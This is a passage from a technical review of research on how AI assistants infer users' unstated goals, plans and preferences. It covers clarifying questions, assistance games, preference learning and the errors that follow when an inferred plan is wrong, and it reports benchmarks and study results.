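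Suppose the tourist's bottlenecks are a bridge, the city centre and an old gate that is closed for repairs. The program first asks whether the tourist needs to see the gate. If so, no route will work. If not, a route over the bridge and through the centre covers everything else they might want. One question is enough in either case, and Tulli and colleagues prove that asking about unreachable places first never increases the expected number of questions.

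On grids of 64 squares, the program asked an average of 3.2 questions in three of the four test environments, compared with 11.6 for a program that asked about every bottleneck. It asked no fewer questions in the fourth, which had few bottlenecks. The calculations took about five minutes, which is slow for a program that gives directions.

In the version published in 2026, Tulli and colleagues added a study in which 54 people compared two robots. The first asked about every possible location or action, and the second asked a single question about a bottleneck. When asked which they would rather buy, 68.5% chose the second. This is good evidence that people dislike long lists of questions, since the first robot asked 22 in the museum scenario. It is weaker evidence for asking about bottlenecks, because the study didn't include a robot that asked a single question about something else.

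The study also gives a reason to doubt the method's assumption that users always answer correctly. Participants' responses matched the best way of doing the task only 68% of the time. Tulli and colleagues attribute this to people picturing the task differently from the robot, but some responses may have been mistakes.

### Can language models find the missing goals?

Sikes and Sreedharan tested whether language models can do this kind of reasoning without a purpose-built algorithm. They generated 500 planning problems, 100 in each of five standard domains. The human in each problem had two to six goals, and the researchers removed at least one from the robot's copy. They also gave the human two to four false beliefs about the starting state. As a result, the human's plan was too short and would work only if those beliefs were true.

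The models received the rules of the domain, the actual starting state, the starting state the human imagined, the human's plan, and the robot's incomplete list of goals. They had to name all the human's goals. An answer was fully correct only if it included every goal and nothing else.

No model asked a question without being told to. This is weak evidence about how they would treat a real user, because the prompt requested a final answer in a set format and nobody was there to reply. In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to write questions. Another language model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, was given the true goals and answered the questions as the human. The models then received the original prompt again with these answers added.

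The table shows the percentage of fully correct answers for the two models that completed most of the problems, with the same wording in both conditions.

| Domain | Gemma, no questions | Gemma, with answers | Qwen, no questions | Qwen, with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 13% | 42% | 19% | 27% |
| Childsnack (making sandwiches) | 20% | 18% | 24% | 13% |
| Driverlog (deliveries) | 31% | 32% | 39% | 31% |
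| Rovers (planetary exploration) | 22% | 21% | 52% | 37% |
| Satellite (taking images) | 4% | 8% | 12% | 11% |

Gemma's improvement in Blocksworld is too large to be chance, but Gemma gained little or nothing in the other domains. Qwen got worse in four of the five domains. Only about 65 of the 100 Rovers problems finished within the limits, so Qwen's drop there amounts to about ten problems, and chance may explain part of it.

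The wording of the prompt also mattered. When a second version told the models outright that the robot's goals were incomplete, the answers helped Gemma in every domain and raised its average from 12% to 27%, but raised Qwen's only from 23% to 24%. Qwen's best average, 29%, came from the first wording with no questions.

One reason for the mixed results is that the models invented more goals after reading the answers. With the first wording, the share of answers with at least one invented goal rose from 17% to 33% for Gemma and from 11% to 36% for Qwen. In Rovers, Qwen found almost as many of the hidden goals as before (70%, down from 75%), but the share of its answers with invented goals rose from 5% to 34%. A short program could catch some invented goals by checking whether each proposed goal is true at the end of the human's plan in the world they imagine. The plan achieves all their goals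 in that world, so any proposed goal that fails the check must be wrong.

The simulated human may have caused some of the inventions. It sometimes added false statements to otherwise correct answers, or claimed that the robot's list of goals was complete. At other times it listed every goal, so the model only had to copy them. Sikes and Sreedharan did not count how often either happened, so it is unclear how much of Gemma's improvement came from reasoning about the human's plan.

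Real users would also make mistakes, but they could rarely recite a full list of their goals. If Mechergui and Sreedharan are right that people leave goals out because they don't think of them, an open question such as "What else do you want?" would work much less well on people than on a language model reading from a list.

Most of the models' questions were more specific than that and used the plan as evidence. One asked whether the human wanted an image of a certain objective, since the plan included calibrating for it. A person could answer this without having thought of the image beforehand. But every model received the complete plan in every test, so the experiment can't show how much the plan helped, or whether a model could recover it by asking. The bank's customer, by contrast, never told the chatbot about the credit card plan. The models were also fairly small, and stronger ones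 would probably do better.

### Asking about the right thing

The models in these experiments already had the information that the human might want something more, but an assistant at work has to infer this. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether assistants do so on 48 computer tasks, using five models in four kinds of agent software. They removed either the goal, the background information or the constraints from the instructions, but still scored each run against the full version.

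| Instructions | Completed the task | Completed it within the constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 12.5% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 0.0% |

The last row resembles the bank example, because the agents finished the job in a way the user would have forbidden. The danger in ordinary work is probably smaller than the 0% suggests, since the researchers supplied tools that broke the unstated rules. But the result shows that an agent can complete a task without any sign that something is missing.

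The agents' questions followed the same pattern. Huang and colleagues estimated how much success would have risen if every agent that asked a question had received the full instructions. The gain was 24 points when the goal was missing, but only 3 when the constraints were missing. Agents with full instructions succeeded about three quarters of the time, so the 3-point gain implies that agents missing constraints asked in only about 4% of runs. These agents can carry on with the task, whereas an agent can tell that it is stuck when it has no goal.

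How often models ask also varies widely. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models incomplete office tasks and a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 used it in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. This is partly habit, since Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found that models often recognise an ambiguous question when asked whether it is ambiguous, but usually still answer it directly.

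In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that models prompted to ask clarifying questions either asked about every request or asked vague questions that missed what they needed to know. The researchers therefore trained a model with two rewards, one based on whether the request was really ambiguous and the other on how much the user's reply raised the probability of the correct answer.

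An assistant can ask a precise question and still miss the problem if it accepts the user's mistake. *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a programmer who sees an error about a missing package and asks an agent to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different environment. If the agent asked which version to install, it would be clarifying a plan that can't fix the error.

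Ruan and colleagues had software experts examine 100 real coding sessions, 47 of which began with an incomplete or incorrect instruction. The agent followed the instruction literally in 22 of these. In 16, it asked a question but still accepted the user's mistaken view of the problem. It found the real problem and acted on it in only 9. The researchers chose sessions with more than eight turns, so flawed instructions may be less common in shorter ones.

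They also wrote 390 test cases in which a simulated user's request is based on a false belief. Models usually proposed better solutions when prompted to infer the user's beliefs and background first. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average score from 24 to 37 out of 100, while a prompt to reason step by step that didn't mention the user's beliefs raised it only to 26. So most of the improvement came from considering what the user believed rather than from thinking for longer.

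An assistant can also state its own plan and let the user find the mistake. *SPEAR* recommends that agents show their provisional assumptions, such as the price, time and airport of a flight, before they commit. If the chatbot had announced that it was about to pay the rent today from the current account, the customer could have objected without the chatbot having to guess that a credit card was involved. This also relies on the user recognising a requirement when they see it, but it works only if the message mentions the account and the customer reads it before the money leaves.

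## Does modelling the plan make preference learning more reliable?

A graduate student who can't afford to fly drives home every holiday. After watching a few of these trips, a system can predict that the student will drive again and help by booking a hire car. But it has not learned whether the student prefers driving. If the student gets a well-paid job, the system may keep booking cars even though the student would now rather fly.

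Predicting what people do, helping them do it and learning what they prefer are different tasks, and a method can succeed at one and fail at the others. Researchers have compared learning with and without a model of the plan or planner on all three tasks, but seldom in the same experiment.

### What people choose and what they can choose

The student example comes from *Learning User Plan Preferences Obfuscated by Feasibility Constraints* (Li, Cushing and colleagues, 2009). They argue that a person's plan shows only what they preferred among the plans available to them. A learner that counts how often someone carries out each plan finds out what they usually do, which is enough to predict their behaviour until the constraints change.

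Their correction compares each choice only with the alternatives that were feasible at the time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the student makes 100 trips.

| Feasible options | Trips | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| Plane or car | 10 | Plane 9, car 1 |
| Car or coach | 90 | Car 72, coach 18 |

The totals are 73 trips by car, 18 by coach and 9 by plane, so a simple count puts the plane last. But in one row the student prefers the plane to the car by 9 to 1, and in the other the car to the coach by 4 to 1. Because the car appears in both rows, the method can infer that the student prefers the plane to the coach by 36 to 1. This assumes, as the Bradley–Terry rule does, that the ratio between two options doesn't depend on what else is available. If two groups of options have nothing in common, the method doesn't compare them.

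Li and colleagues tested the correction on simulated users whose preferences they knew. They made the constraints severe, so that the plans a user liked least were the ones most often feasible. The learner then predicted which of two plans the user preferred, gaining a point for a right answer, losing one for a wrong answer and scoring nothing if it declined. The correction raised the average score from 0.34 to 0.85 in a delivery task and from 0.61 to 0.71 in a mining game. The uncorrected learner always answered, so it was right 67% of the time in the delivery task and 80% in the mining game. The corrected learner was right at most 92% and 85% of the time, depending on how often it declined.

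This is direct evidence about recovered preferences, but the size of the gain depends on constraints that the researchers designed to mislead. The method also needs a list of feasible alternatives, which the researchers supplied. It assumes the user knew about all of them, so it can't distinguish a student who has never heard of a cheap flight from one who prefers the car.

A hidden plan can also be a constraint. For a user who has to make slides in an hour, a short draft may not be a real option. The correction could allow for that only if the system already knew about the slides.

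### Learning what people believe about the controls

People can also act sensibly on a wrong idea of what their actions do. Suppose someone flying a drone thinks the control stick works the other way round. They push it to bring the drone towards a landing pad, and it flies away instead. An observer who assumes they understand the controls will infer that they wanted the drone to move away from the pad.

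*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) proposes first learning what a user believes about the rules, then using those beliefs to interpret the user's behaviour. The user starts with tasks whose goals the system knows. The system looks for a version of the rules under which the user's actions would have been nearly optimal, then uses those rules to infer what the user wants in new tasks. It needs several training tasks because, with only one, it could explain any behaviour by supposing that the user thinks every button leads straight to the goal.

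In a simulated grid world, standard inverse reinforcement learning failed to recover the rewards of users with false beliefs about the rules, but it recovered them accurately when it used a learned model of those beliefs. Learning the beliefs and rewards together did better than a random policy but much worse than learning the beliefs first. Reddy and colleagues connect this to Armstrong and Mindermann's work on why beliefs and rewards are hard to separate.

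They then recruited 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. People played as though gravity were weaker than it was, and the algorithm found that their actions made more sense in a slower version of the game. For each button a player pressed, the assistant worked out where the player expected the craft to go and chose the control that would come closest to taking it there:

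$$a = \arg\min_{a'} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(T_{\text{user}}(s' \mid s, a_{\text{pressed}}) \,\|\, T_{\text{real}}(s' \mid s, a')\big)$$

T_user gives the probabilities the player assigns to each possible next state s′, T_real gives the real probabilities, and D_KL measures how much the two differ.

Players landed significantly more often with the assistant and crashed less. Their agreement that the game had carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a scale from 1 to 7. This is good evidence that the assistant helped, but weaker evidence that the system had found the players' real beliefs, because the assistant also slowed the craft by 30% and the study had no condition that slowed the game without modelling the players. The assistant did not learn a preference from the players either. It inferred where they wanted the craft to be a moment later, without needing information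 about where they wanted to land.

The method also requires the user's beliefs to stay the same while the system learns them. That is reasonable for someone who has practised and still finds the controls confusing, but beginners correct their beliefs as they play.

### Learning the planner from data

Both methods described so far correct for one known source of error. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried instead to learn what errors people make. They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer who wrongly attributes this to impatience might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing.

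Shah and colleagues' system uses a neural network as the planner. The network receives a map and a reward function and returns a policy. If the reward is known, the system adjusts the network until its policy matches the person's, and if the network is fixed, it adjusts the reward. Behaviour alone can't separate a person's planning from their reward, so Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and add one of two further assumptions. In one version, they give the system the rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 examples. In the other, they give it none but assume that people are nearly rational, so the system starts with a network trained to plan optimally, then adjusts the network and the rewards together.

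They tested both versions on 12 simulated people moving around a grid. Six either planned perfectly or had one systematic bias, such as impatience, short-sightedness or overconfidence. The other six were the same but chose actions with Boltzmann noise. The score is the share of the available reward that an optimal planner would collect by pursuing the inferred reward function.

| How the system models the person | People without noise | People with noise |
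|---|---|---|
| Network trained on optimal planning | 87% | 47% |
| Network trained on Boltzmann rationality | 75% | 85% |
| Learned network, some rewards known | 87% | 92% |
| Learned network, no rewards known | 87% | 86% |
| Exact planning algorithm, no bias | 96% | 48% |

The learned networks did at least as well as the better of the two fixed assumptions in each column, without information about which one applied, which supports learning the planner. But Shah and colleagues conclude that approximating planning with a neural network loses more than this flexibility gains, because the exact algorithm recovered 98% of the reward from a perfectly rational person and the learned networks recovered less than 90%.

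Their full results favour the learned planner more than that. The exact algorithm does better for people without noise, but far worse for the noisy ones. A wrong assumption about noise did more damage in these tests than ignoring the biases, perhaps because someone who takes a strange route but stops on the best square still reveals which square is best.

The researchers also measured how well each method predicted a person's moves after the walls changed position. These are the results for the perfectly rational person.

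| Method | Reward recovered | Moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Planner and reward learned together from scratch | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Planner and reward learned together, starting from optimal planning | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Planner learned from known rewards | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Exact planning algorithm | 98.1% | 25.7% |

The method in the first row predicted best but recovered almost none of the reward, while the worst predictor recovered the most. High accuracy is difficult for any method because several moves are often equally good. But a network that learns from scratch can also fit the behaviour by pairing almost any reward with a suitable planner. A developer who compared these methods by their predictions would therefore have picked the one that had learned almost nothing about what the person wanted.

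### An assistant that has to guess the house

These methods learn about a person and only then use what they have learned. An assistance game combines the two. A person and an assistant act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the person knows the goal θ that determines it. The aim is to find behaviour for both that maximises

$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

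where H is the human and R the assistant. An assistant trained on this objective gains nothing by persuading the person that bad work is good, because its reward depends on the real goal and not on the person's approval. It can also gain by asking, or by waiting to see what the person does next.

Earlier assistance games had about ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰, set in Minecraft, where the assistant helps someone build a house without seeing the design. The grid is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and each position can hold one of ten block types, including air. Correctly placing or removing a block earns 1 point, and doing so incorrectly loses 1.

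The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero instead separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. Its network looks at everything that has happened so far and makes four estimates:

- which type of block belongs at each position
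- what the person will do next
- which actions look promising for the assistant
- how much reward is still to come.

A search program then uses these estimates to simulate possible sequences of actions by both players and picks the assistant's next move. If the network gives stone a 70% probability at some position, placing it there has an expected immediate reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. At 40%, the expected reward is −0.2, so the assistant would do better to work elsewhere until the person has revealed more. It can start some jobs early, such as digging the foundations, because they require little knowledge of the design.

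The table shows results with a simulated builder, averaged over 1,000 houses not used in training. Each action places or removes a block.

| Assistant | Actions by the builder | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Predicts and performs the builder's likely actions | 240 | 2.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on a human assistant | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

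AssistanceZero reduced the builder's work by 27%, while the other assistants barely helped. Factors other than inferring the goal explain some of that difference. The fine-tuned assistant learned to imitate a human expert from only nine recorded sessions, whereas AssistanceZero trained in simulation with a reward based on the real design. The test also used the same simulated builder that AssistanceZero had trained with.

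The comparison with PPO is fairer, since both algorithms were trained in the same game with the same simulated builder. The builder needed 200 actions when working alone, 191 with the best version of PPO and 158 with AssistanceZero. Adding goal prediction to PPO's training did not help, and in the best version it reduced the assistant's share of the house from 7.2% to 2.8%. The prediction seems to be useful only when the assistant plans with it. Without a memory of what the builder had done, AssistanceZero contributed nothing.

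Sixteen people then built houses alone and with each of three assistants, in varying order and without knowing which assistant they had. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated AssistanceZero 3.1 for helpfulness, the fine-tuned assistant 1.7 and a human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the person removed a block or two, it removed the other extra blocks.

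This is the strongest evidence so far that planning with an inferred goal helps real people. But the experimenters gave each participant a randomly chosen house blueprint. The assistant worked out what was on the blueprint, but this would have taught it nothing about what kind of house the person would like to live in.

### Which model of people trains the best assistant?

An assistant in such a game needs a model of the person before it can learn anything from them. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that the assistant's beliefs after seeing an action depend on the person's whole policy, including what they would have done with a different goal. For example, a block at the corner of a plot is strong evidence of a large house if people building small houses never put one there.

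Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of the builder. Two were trained only to maximise reward, and one of these approximated Boltzmann rationality. Three were trained to imitate recordings of five people over 18 sessions. The last three combined imitation with planning, using a search program that looks for rewarding actions but favours those a person would be likely to take. The table shows both reward-maximising models and the best predictor from each of the other two groups. The first column gives the geometric mean of the probabilities each model assigned to people's actual actions.

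| Model of the builder | Probability of the real action | House finished after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward maximiser (PPO) | 0.0005% | 99% |
| Reward maximiser (AlphaZero) | 0.1% | 100% |
| Imitation | 15% | 41% |
| Imitation with planning | 14% | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The reward maximisers built much faster than people and were very poor at predicting them. The imitators predicted individual actions best but worked too slowly, probably because small errors accumulated. Adding planning made the predictions slightly less accurate but brought the pace close to real people's.

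The researchers then trained an assistant with each model and tested each assistant with all eight models. The reward-maximising models produced the worst assistants, and imitation with planning produced the best. One likely reason the reward-maximising models did worst is that an assistant trained only with near-perfect builders treats a misplaced block as part of the design. Pure imitation predicted people slightly better than imitation with planning but produced worse assistants, so a model's predictive accuracy is an imperfect guide to how helpful its assistants will be.

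Eighteen sessions were enough for good imitation because everyone was doing the same kind of task, with a visible goal and a short list of actions. Nobody has a comparable recording of how people with known purposes choose between drafts. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) extends assistance games to conversation and describes users' goals in ordinary language. It still tests the assistant on simulated users, although the assistant's model of the user differs from the simulated user, which is more realistic than using the same model for both.

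### Asking a language model to name the purpose first

In *Training LLMs with Reinforcement Learning for Intent-Aware Personalized Question Answering*, Amirizaniani, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained six language models to write down a guess about what someone wants before answering them. One person who asks "Should I change my job?" may want a comparison of their options, while another may want help understanding why they are unhappy. The model reads the question and the user's account of their situation, lists possible intentions, and then writes an answer.

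Another language model scores each answer by how well it covers the points that matter to the user. Training rewards high scores and penalises an answer if it resembles one written without considering the user's intention, or if it scores no better than that one. On average, the trained models scored about 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.51 for the strongest alternative for each model, a relative gain of about 7.5%.

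Other results in the paper make it doubtful that inferring the intention caused the gain. When the researchers removed the penalty for generic answers but still had the models infer intentions, the average score fell to 0.505, while the strongest alternatives averaged 0.506. Merely prompting a model to consider the user's intention also made little difference. It lowered the instruction-tuned Gemma 3's score from 0.546 to 0.538.

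Amirizaniani and colleagues also replaced the inferred intention with a random one or removed it, and scores dropped sharply. They take this as evidence that the inferred intentions are accurate. But on questions about art and entertainment, one trained model scored 0.07 without an intention, while the same model had scored 0.29 before it was trained, with no personalisation. The two tests may not use exactly the same scale, but a gap this large suggests that the trained model had come to depend on the intention text being present. A better control would be a model trained with the same rewards, including the penalty for generic answers, but never asked to name an intention. Human judges would also help, because the same judge model supplied both the training rewards and the final scores.

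*Inferring the Unspoken* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) more cleanly separates inferring a preference from using it. A simulated household robot sees three examples of how a user does things and then receives an incomplete instruction, such as to prepare an apple. The right plan depends on the user's rule, such as where to put fruit or whether to cook before cleaning. The researchers compared a model that plans directly from the examples, one that first states the user's preference, and one that is told the true preference. The table gives the average number of edits needed to turn each plan into the correct one. Correct plans averaged about 16 steps for rules about where things go and 36 for rules about order.

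| Model | Plans directly | States the preference first | Is told the preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, from text | 14.0 | 7.5 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, from text | 14.1 | 8.2 | 4.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, from video | 16.6 | 8.4 | 5.2 |
| EILEV, from video | 23.0 | 23.0 | 18.9 |

Stating the preference before planning closed 72% of the gap between GPT-5.5's performance when planning directly and its performance when given the true preference. It made no difference for EILEV, a small model built to learn from video examples, because EILEV identified the preference correctly only 36% of the time.

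When Xu and colleagues asked Gemini to infer the preference silently and output only the plan, it achieved about three quarters of the improvement gained by stating the preference first. The models that stated a preference also had extra help, because their prompt listed all the possible preferences and the prompt for planning directly did not. An explicit statement is still useful because a user can read and correct it.

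The benchmark also tests whether a model has learned anything from the user's behaviour. GPT-5.5 identified 82% of the preferences about where things go without the three examples, and 92% with them, so it could evidently guess most of these from common sense and the list. For preferences about the order of tasks, the examples raised its accuracy from 19% to 78%, which is much better evidence of learning from behaviour.

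But these users follow their rules in every example. They never leave the fruit out because the fridge is full, or skip the cleaning because guests have arrived. The test therefore doesn't cover the problem Li, Cushing and colleagues set out to solve, which is that circumstances can lead people to act against their preferences.

### Helping without inferring the goal

In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) avoid inferring goals by training assistants to increase a person's empowerment, meaning how much control the person has over what happens next. An assistant might clear a blocked doorway without knowing which room the person is heading for. They report cases in which this works better than goal inference because the person's goal is ambiguous or missing from the assistant's list of possible goals.

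*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) gives a theoretical reason why this can work. If the person cares enough about the long term, the assistant's empowerment objective is a lower bound on a measure of how well they can do by their own reward function. The simplest form of the proof assumes that every reward function is equally likely. That assumption suits an assistant that knows nothing about its user, but it fits much less well once the assistant has seen the user open a slide file, because some goals are then far more probable than others.

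*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to programming. The assistant learns to write the longest stretch of code whose probability under a language model exceeds a threshold, then hands control back to the programmer. Suppose the next four lines have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, each given the lines before it. With a threshold of 0.6, the assistant would write the first three lines, which have a combined probability of 0.68, and stop before the fourth, which would lower it to 0.34. The fourth line probably involves a decision, which the assistant leaves to the programmer.

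Keeping a person's options open is a serious alternative to preference learning when the aim is to save effort, and it makes fewer assumptions about what people want. It can't replace preference learning when the assistant has to make the decision itself. For example, if someone asks for a finished talk, the assistant has to write either a long version or a short one, and it can't choose between them by keeping the person's options open.

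### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies tested whether modelling a person's plan improves what a system learns about their lasting preferences. The Lunar Lander players and Minecraft builders were real people, but the experimenters gave them their goals. The experimenters also set the goals in MindZero's household tests. The studies that checked whether the system had recovered the right preferences or rewards used simulated users. Knox and colleagues' regret model learned better reward functions from real people's choices, but those people were applying the scoring rules of a game they had just been taught.

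Simulation is popular because the simulated user's beliefs and goals are known. *Mind2Dialogue* (2026), for example, generates conversations along with the user's changing beliefs and goals. A teacher model receives this information when it writes its replies, and a student model is trained to give similar replies without it. This provides far more labelled examples than anyone could collect from real users, but the student can only learn about the kinds of people the simulator produces.

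A direct test would follow people who use an assistant for their own work. Two versions of the assistant would learn from the same choices and edits with the same amount of computation, but only one would represent the user's plan. The comparison would matter most when the plan changed, for example when someone who had spent a month making slides had to write a letter. If the plan-aware version had separated the user's lasting preferences from the needs of the current task, its lead should be largest then. A third version given another user's plans would show whether any benefit came from having the right plan or just from a longer prompt.

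Such a study would not have to be very large. If one version predicted 60% of people's choices after a change of plan and the other predicted 70%, about 350 independent choices for each version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Choices by the same person are not independent, so the study would need more choices than that, from many people.

Finding the right answers to compare against would be harder. People could say what they would choose with more time or a different audience, but they may not know. Their tastes may also change during the study. Researchers could ask people some of the same questions twice, a few weeks apart, to see how often their answers agree. If people repeat their earlier answer only 80% of the time, a system that matches 75% of their later answers may have learned most of what is stable in their preferences.

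## What goes wrong when the inferred plan is wrong?

An assistant that infers people's plans will sometimes infer the wrong one, and the error can spread to the preferences it learns. A choice reflects both what an option is worth in itself and what the person expects to do with it afterwards. In the notation of reinforcement learning, the value of taking action a in state s is

$$Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + \gamma V(s')$$

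where r is the immediate reward and V(s′) is the value of what the person expects to follow. Choices only reveal differences in Q. If the assistant is wrong about V, its estimate of the reward has to absorb the error:

$$\hat{r}(s, a) = r(s, a) + \gamma \big( V_{\text{person}}(s') - V_{\text{assumed}}(s') \big)$$

Suppose two users' choices both show that a long draft is worth 2 more to them than a short one. One likes long text. The other doesn't care about length but is making slides, for which the long draft is more useful. The table shows how much each would appear to like long text for its own sake.

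| | Assistant assumes no further plan | Assistant assumes slides |
|---|---|---|
| Likes long text | 2 (right) | 0 (wrong) |
| Is making slides | 2 (wrong) | 0 (right) |

In the top right cell, the assistant mistakes a sincere preference for part of a plan. More choices of the same kind would not correct the mistake, because the assistant would attribute them all to the imaginary slides.

### Treating a means as an end

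Someone can send a report now, which is worth 8 to them, or make slides now and give a talk one step later. Making slides is worth nothing in itself, and the talk is worth 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, the slides and talk together are worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the person makes slides. But an observer could also suppose that making slides is worth 9 and the talk is worth nothing. The total is still 9, so this predicts the same behaviour. If the organisers cancelled the talk, the person would send the report, but an assistant with the observer's reward function would still make slides.

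Researchers call this way of moving reward between steps potential shaping. It replaces a reward function R with

$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where Φ assigns any number to each state. In the example, Φ is 10 once the slides are finished and 0 otherwise. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that potential shaping never changes how a reward function ranks policies in the original environment. So watching people there can't expose the mistake, much as watching only the first 99 days of a boring task would not reveal the goal on day 100. They also show that none of the standard models of how people choose, even if correct, can guarantee that the learned reward function will still lead to the right behaviour once actions have different effects.

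### Options the person never considered

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its bright packaging makes it the only one they notice. The shop also sells a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets will infer that they like bright packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

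For example, suppose the robot considers two equally probable hypotheses: the bright packet is worth 2 more to the shopper than the cheap one, or the cheap one is worth 2 more. By the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, a shopper who saw both would buy the bright one 88% of the time under the first hypothesis and 12% under the second. If the robot assumes the shopper saw both, it gives the first hypothesis a probability of 88% after one purchase of the bright packet and more than 99% after three. But if the shopper noticed only the bright packet each time, the probability should still be 50%, because the shopper would have bought it under either hypothesis.

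Freedman and colleagues tested the effect of such errors using simulated people who showed a robot a route across a grid with patches of lava. The robot's list of possible routes differed from the person's. The table shows the average regret, which here means the reward lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real options. A negative number means the wrong list happened to help.

| Robot's list, compared with the person's | Could the person take the best route? | Average regret |
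|---|---|---|
| Leaves routes out | Yes | 0.04 |
| Adds routes | Yes | −0.04 |
| Leaves some out and adds others | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds routes | No | 0.23 |
| Leaves some out and adds others | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was 0 in every row, so a wrong list often did no harm. In the last row, one of the 24 cases accounted for about half of the total regret. The harm there came from people whose real options were all bad. They chose the least bad route, but every other route on the robot's list was better, so the robot inferred that they wanted to spend a long time walking through lava.

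Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a long list of options. A list of everything the person could have done includes whatever they rejected, so their choice can't look like the worst option. But this works only if the person had at least two options, and the peanut shopper noticed only one. A long list can also mislead the robot when the person has several options. In another test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal. The robot treated a lava-free route that stopped elsewhere as one the person had rejected, and its regret was 0.67.

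A hidden plan can cause the same error, because it can limit which options a person considers.

### Settling on one plan too soon

After the user picked the long draft, the probability that they were making slides was 53%. Suppose an assistant rounds this up to 99% and starts building slides. The user then writes a few full paragraphs, which is six times as likely if they like long text as if they're making slides. This evidence would lower a probability of 53% to 16%, but it lowers 99% only to 94%. It would take three pieces of evidence this strong, including this one, to bring the probability below one half. An assistant that had rounded up to 100% would never change its mind, because Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of zero.

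A moving assistant can do harm before it has enough evidence to correct a wrong inference. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, simulated a drone crossing a room, using recordings of 16 people walking. Some of them had to walk round a coffee spill that the drone didn't know about. A drone with fixed, high confidence in its predictions expected them to go straight to their goal, so it kept to its course and came dangerously close to them.

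### A plan that is missing from the list

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot arm that carries a cup past someone. The person pushes the arm away because it is too close. The robot doesn't measure its distance from people, but it does measure the cup's height above the table. The push happens to lower the cup, so the robot learns to carry cups closer to the table.

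Tracking uncertainty in the usual way doesn't prevent this because, as Bobu and colleagues point out, a Bayesian robot estimates which of its hypotheses is correct without checking whether any of them is. In their experiments, pushes meant to change something the robot didn't measure also shifted things it did measure, enough to cause substantial unintended learning.

If a user deletes a paragraph because it mentions a colleague who has resigned, an assistant that tracks only length and tone may wrongly conclude that the user likes short documents.

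### People who are still learning

Most methods assume a person's behaviour comes from one settled policy. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) simulated people who were still learning how a small grid world worked. An observer had to identify their reward function from 25 equally probable candidates. When it assumed the learners had already mastered the task, it gave the true reward function a probability barely above the initial 4%, even after watching 181 attempts. It did about as badly when it mistook experienced people for learners.

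The early attempts misled the observer most. Giles and Chan think this helps justify the common practice of letting people rehearse before researchers start recording. An assistant could similarly give less weight to a user's first week with a new program, when the user may be clicking on things to find out what they do.

A beginner's choices can also reveal preferences that an expert's choices don't. Suppose there are two buttons, and each gives an apple or a banana at random. An expert knows that the buttons are equivalent, so their choices don't show which fruit they prefer. A beginner who gets an apple and presses the same button again probably likes apples, while one who switches probably prefers bananas. The observer can learn this only if it knows that the person is a beginner.

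The observer's model of learning did not have to be exact. Giles and Chan varied a parameter, from 0 to 1, that controls how much learners rely on later rewards versus their existing estimates. When its true value was 0.5, an observer that assumed any value from 0 to 0.8 gave the true reward function a probability of at least 20%. This is encouraging, but the simulated learners followed simple textbook algorithms, while real people also learn from advice, manuals and the assistant.

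### Assistants that create their own evidence

An assistant's suggestions can change the behaviour it learns from, as the experts' advice did in the Lumière study. Suppose an assistant offers to turn each draft into slides. It assumes that 70% of users who want slides will accept, and only 10% of users who don't want them. But accepting takes one click, and 60% of the users who don't want slides accept out of curiosity or politeness. If the two groups are equally common, the assistant will calculate a 99.7% chance that a user who has accepted three times wants slides, when the actual chance is 61%.

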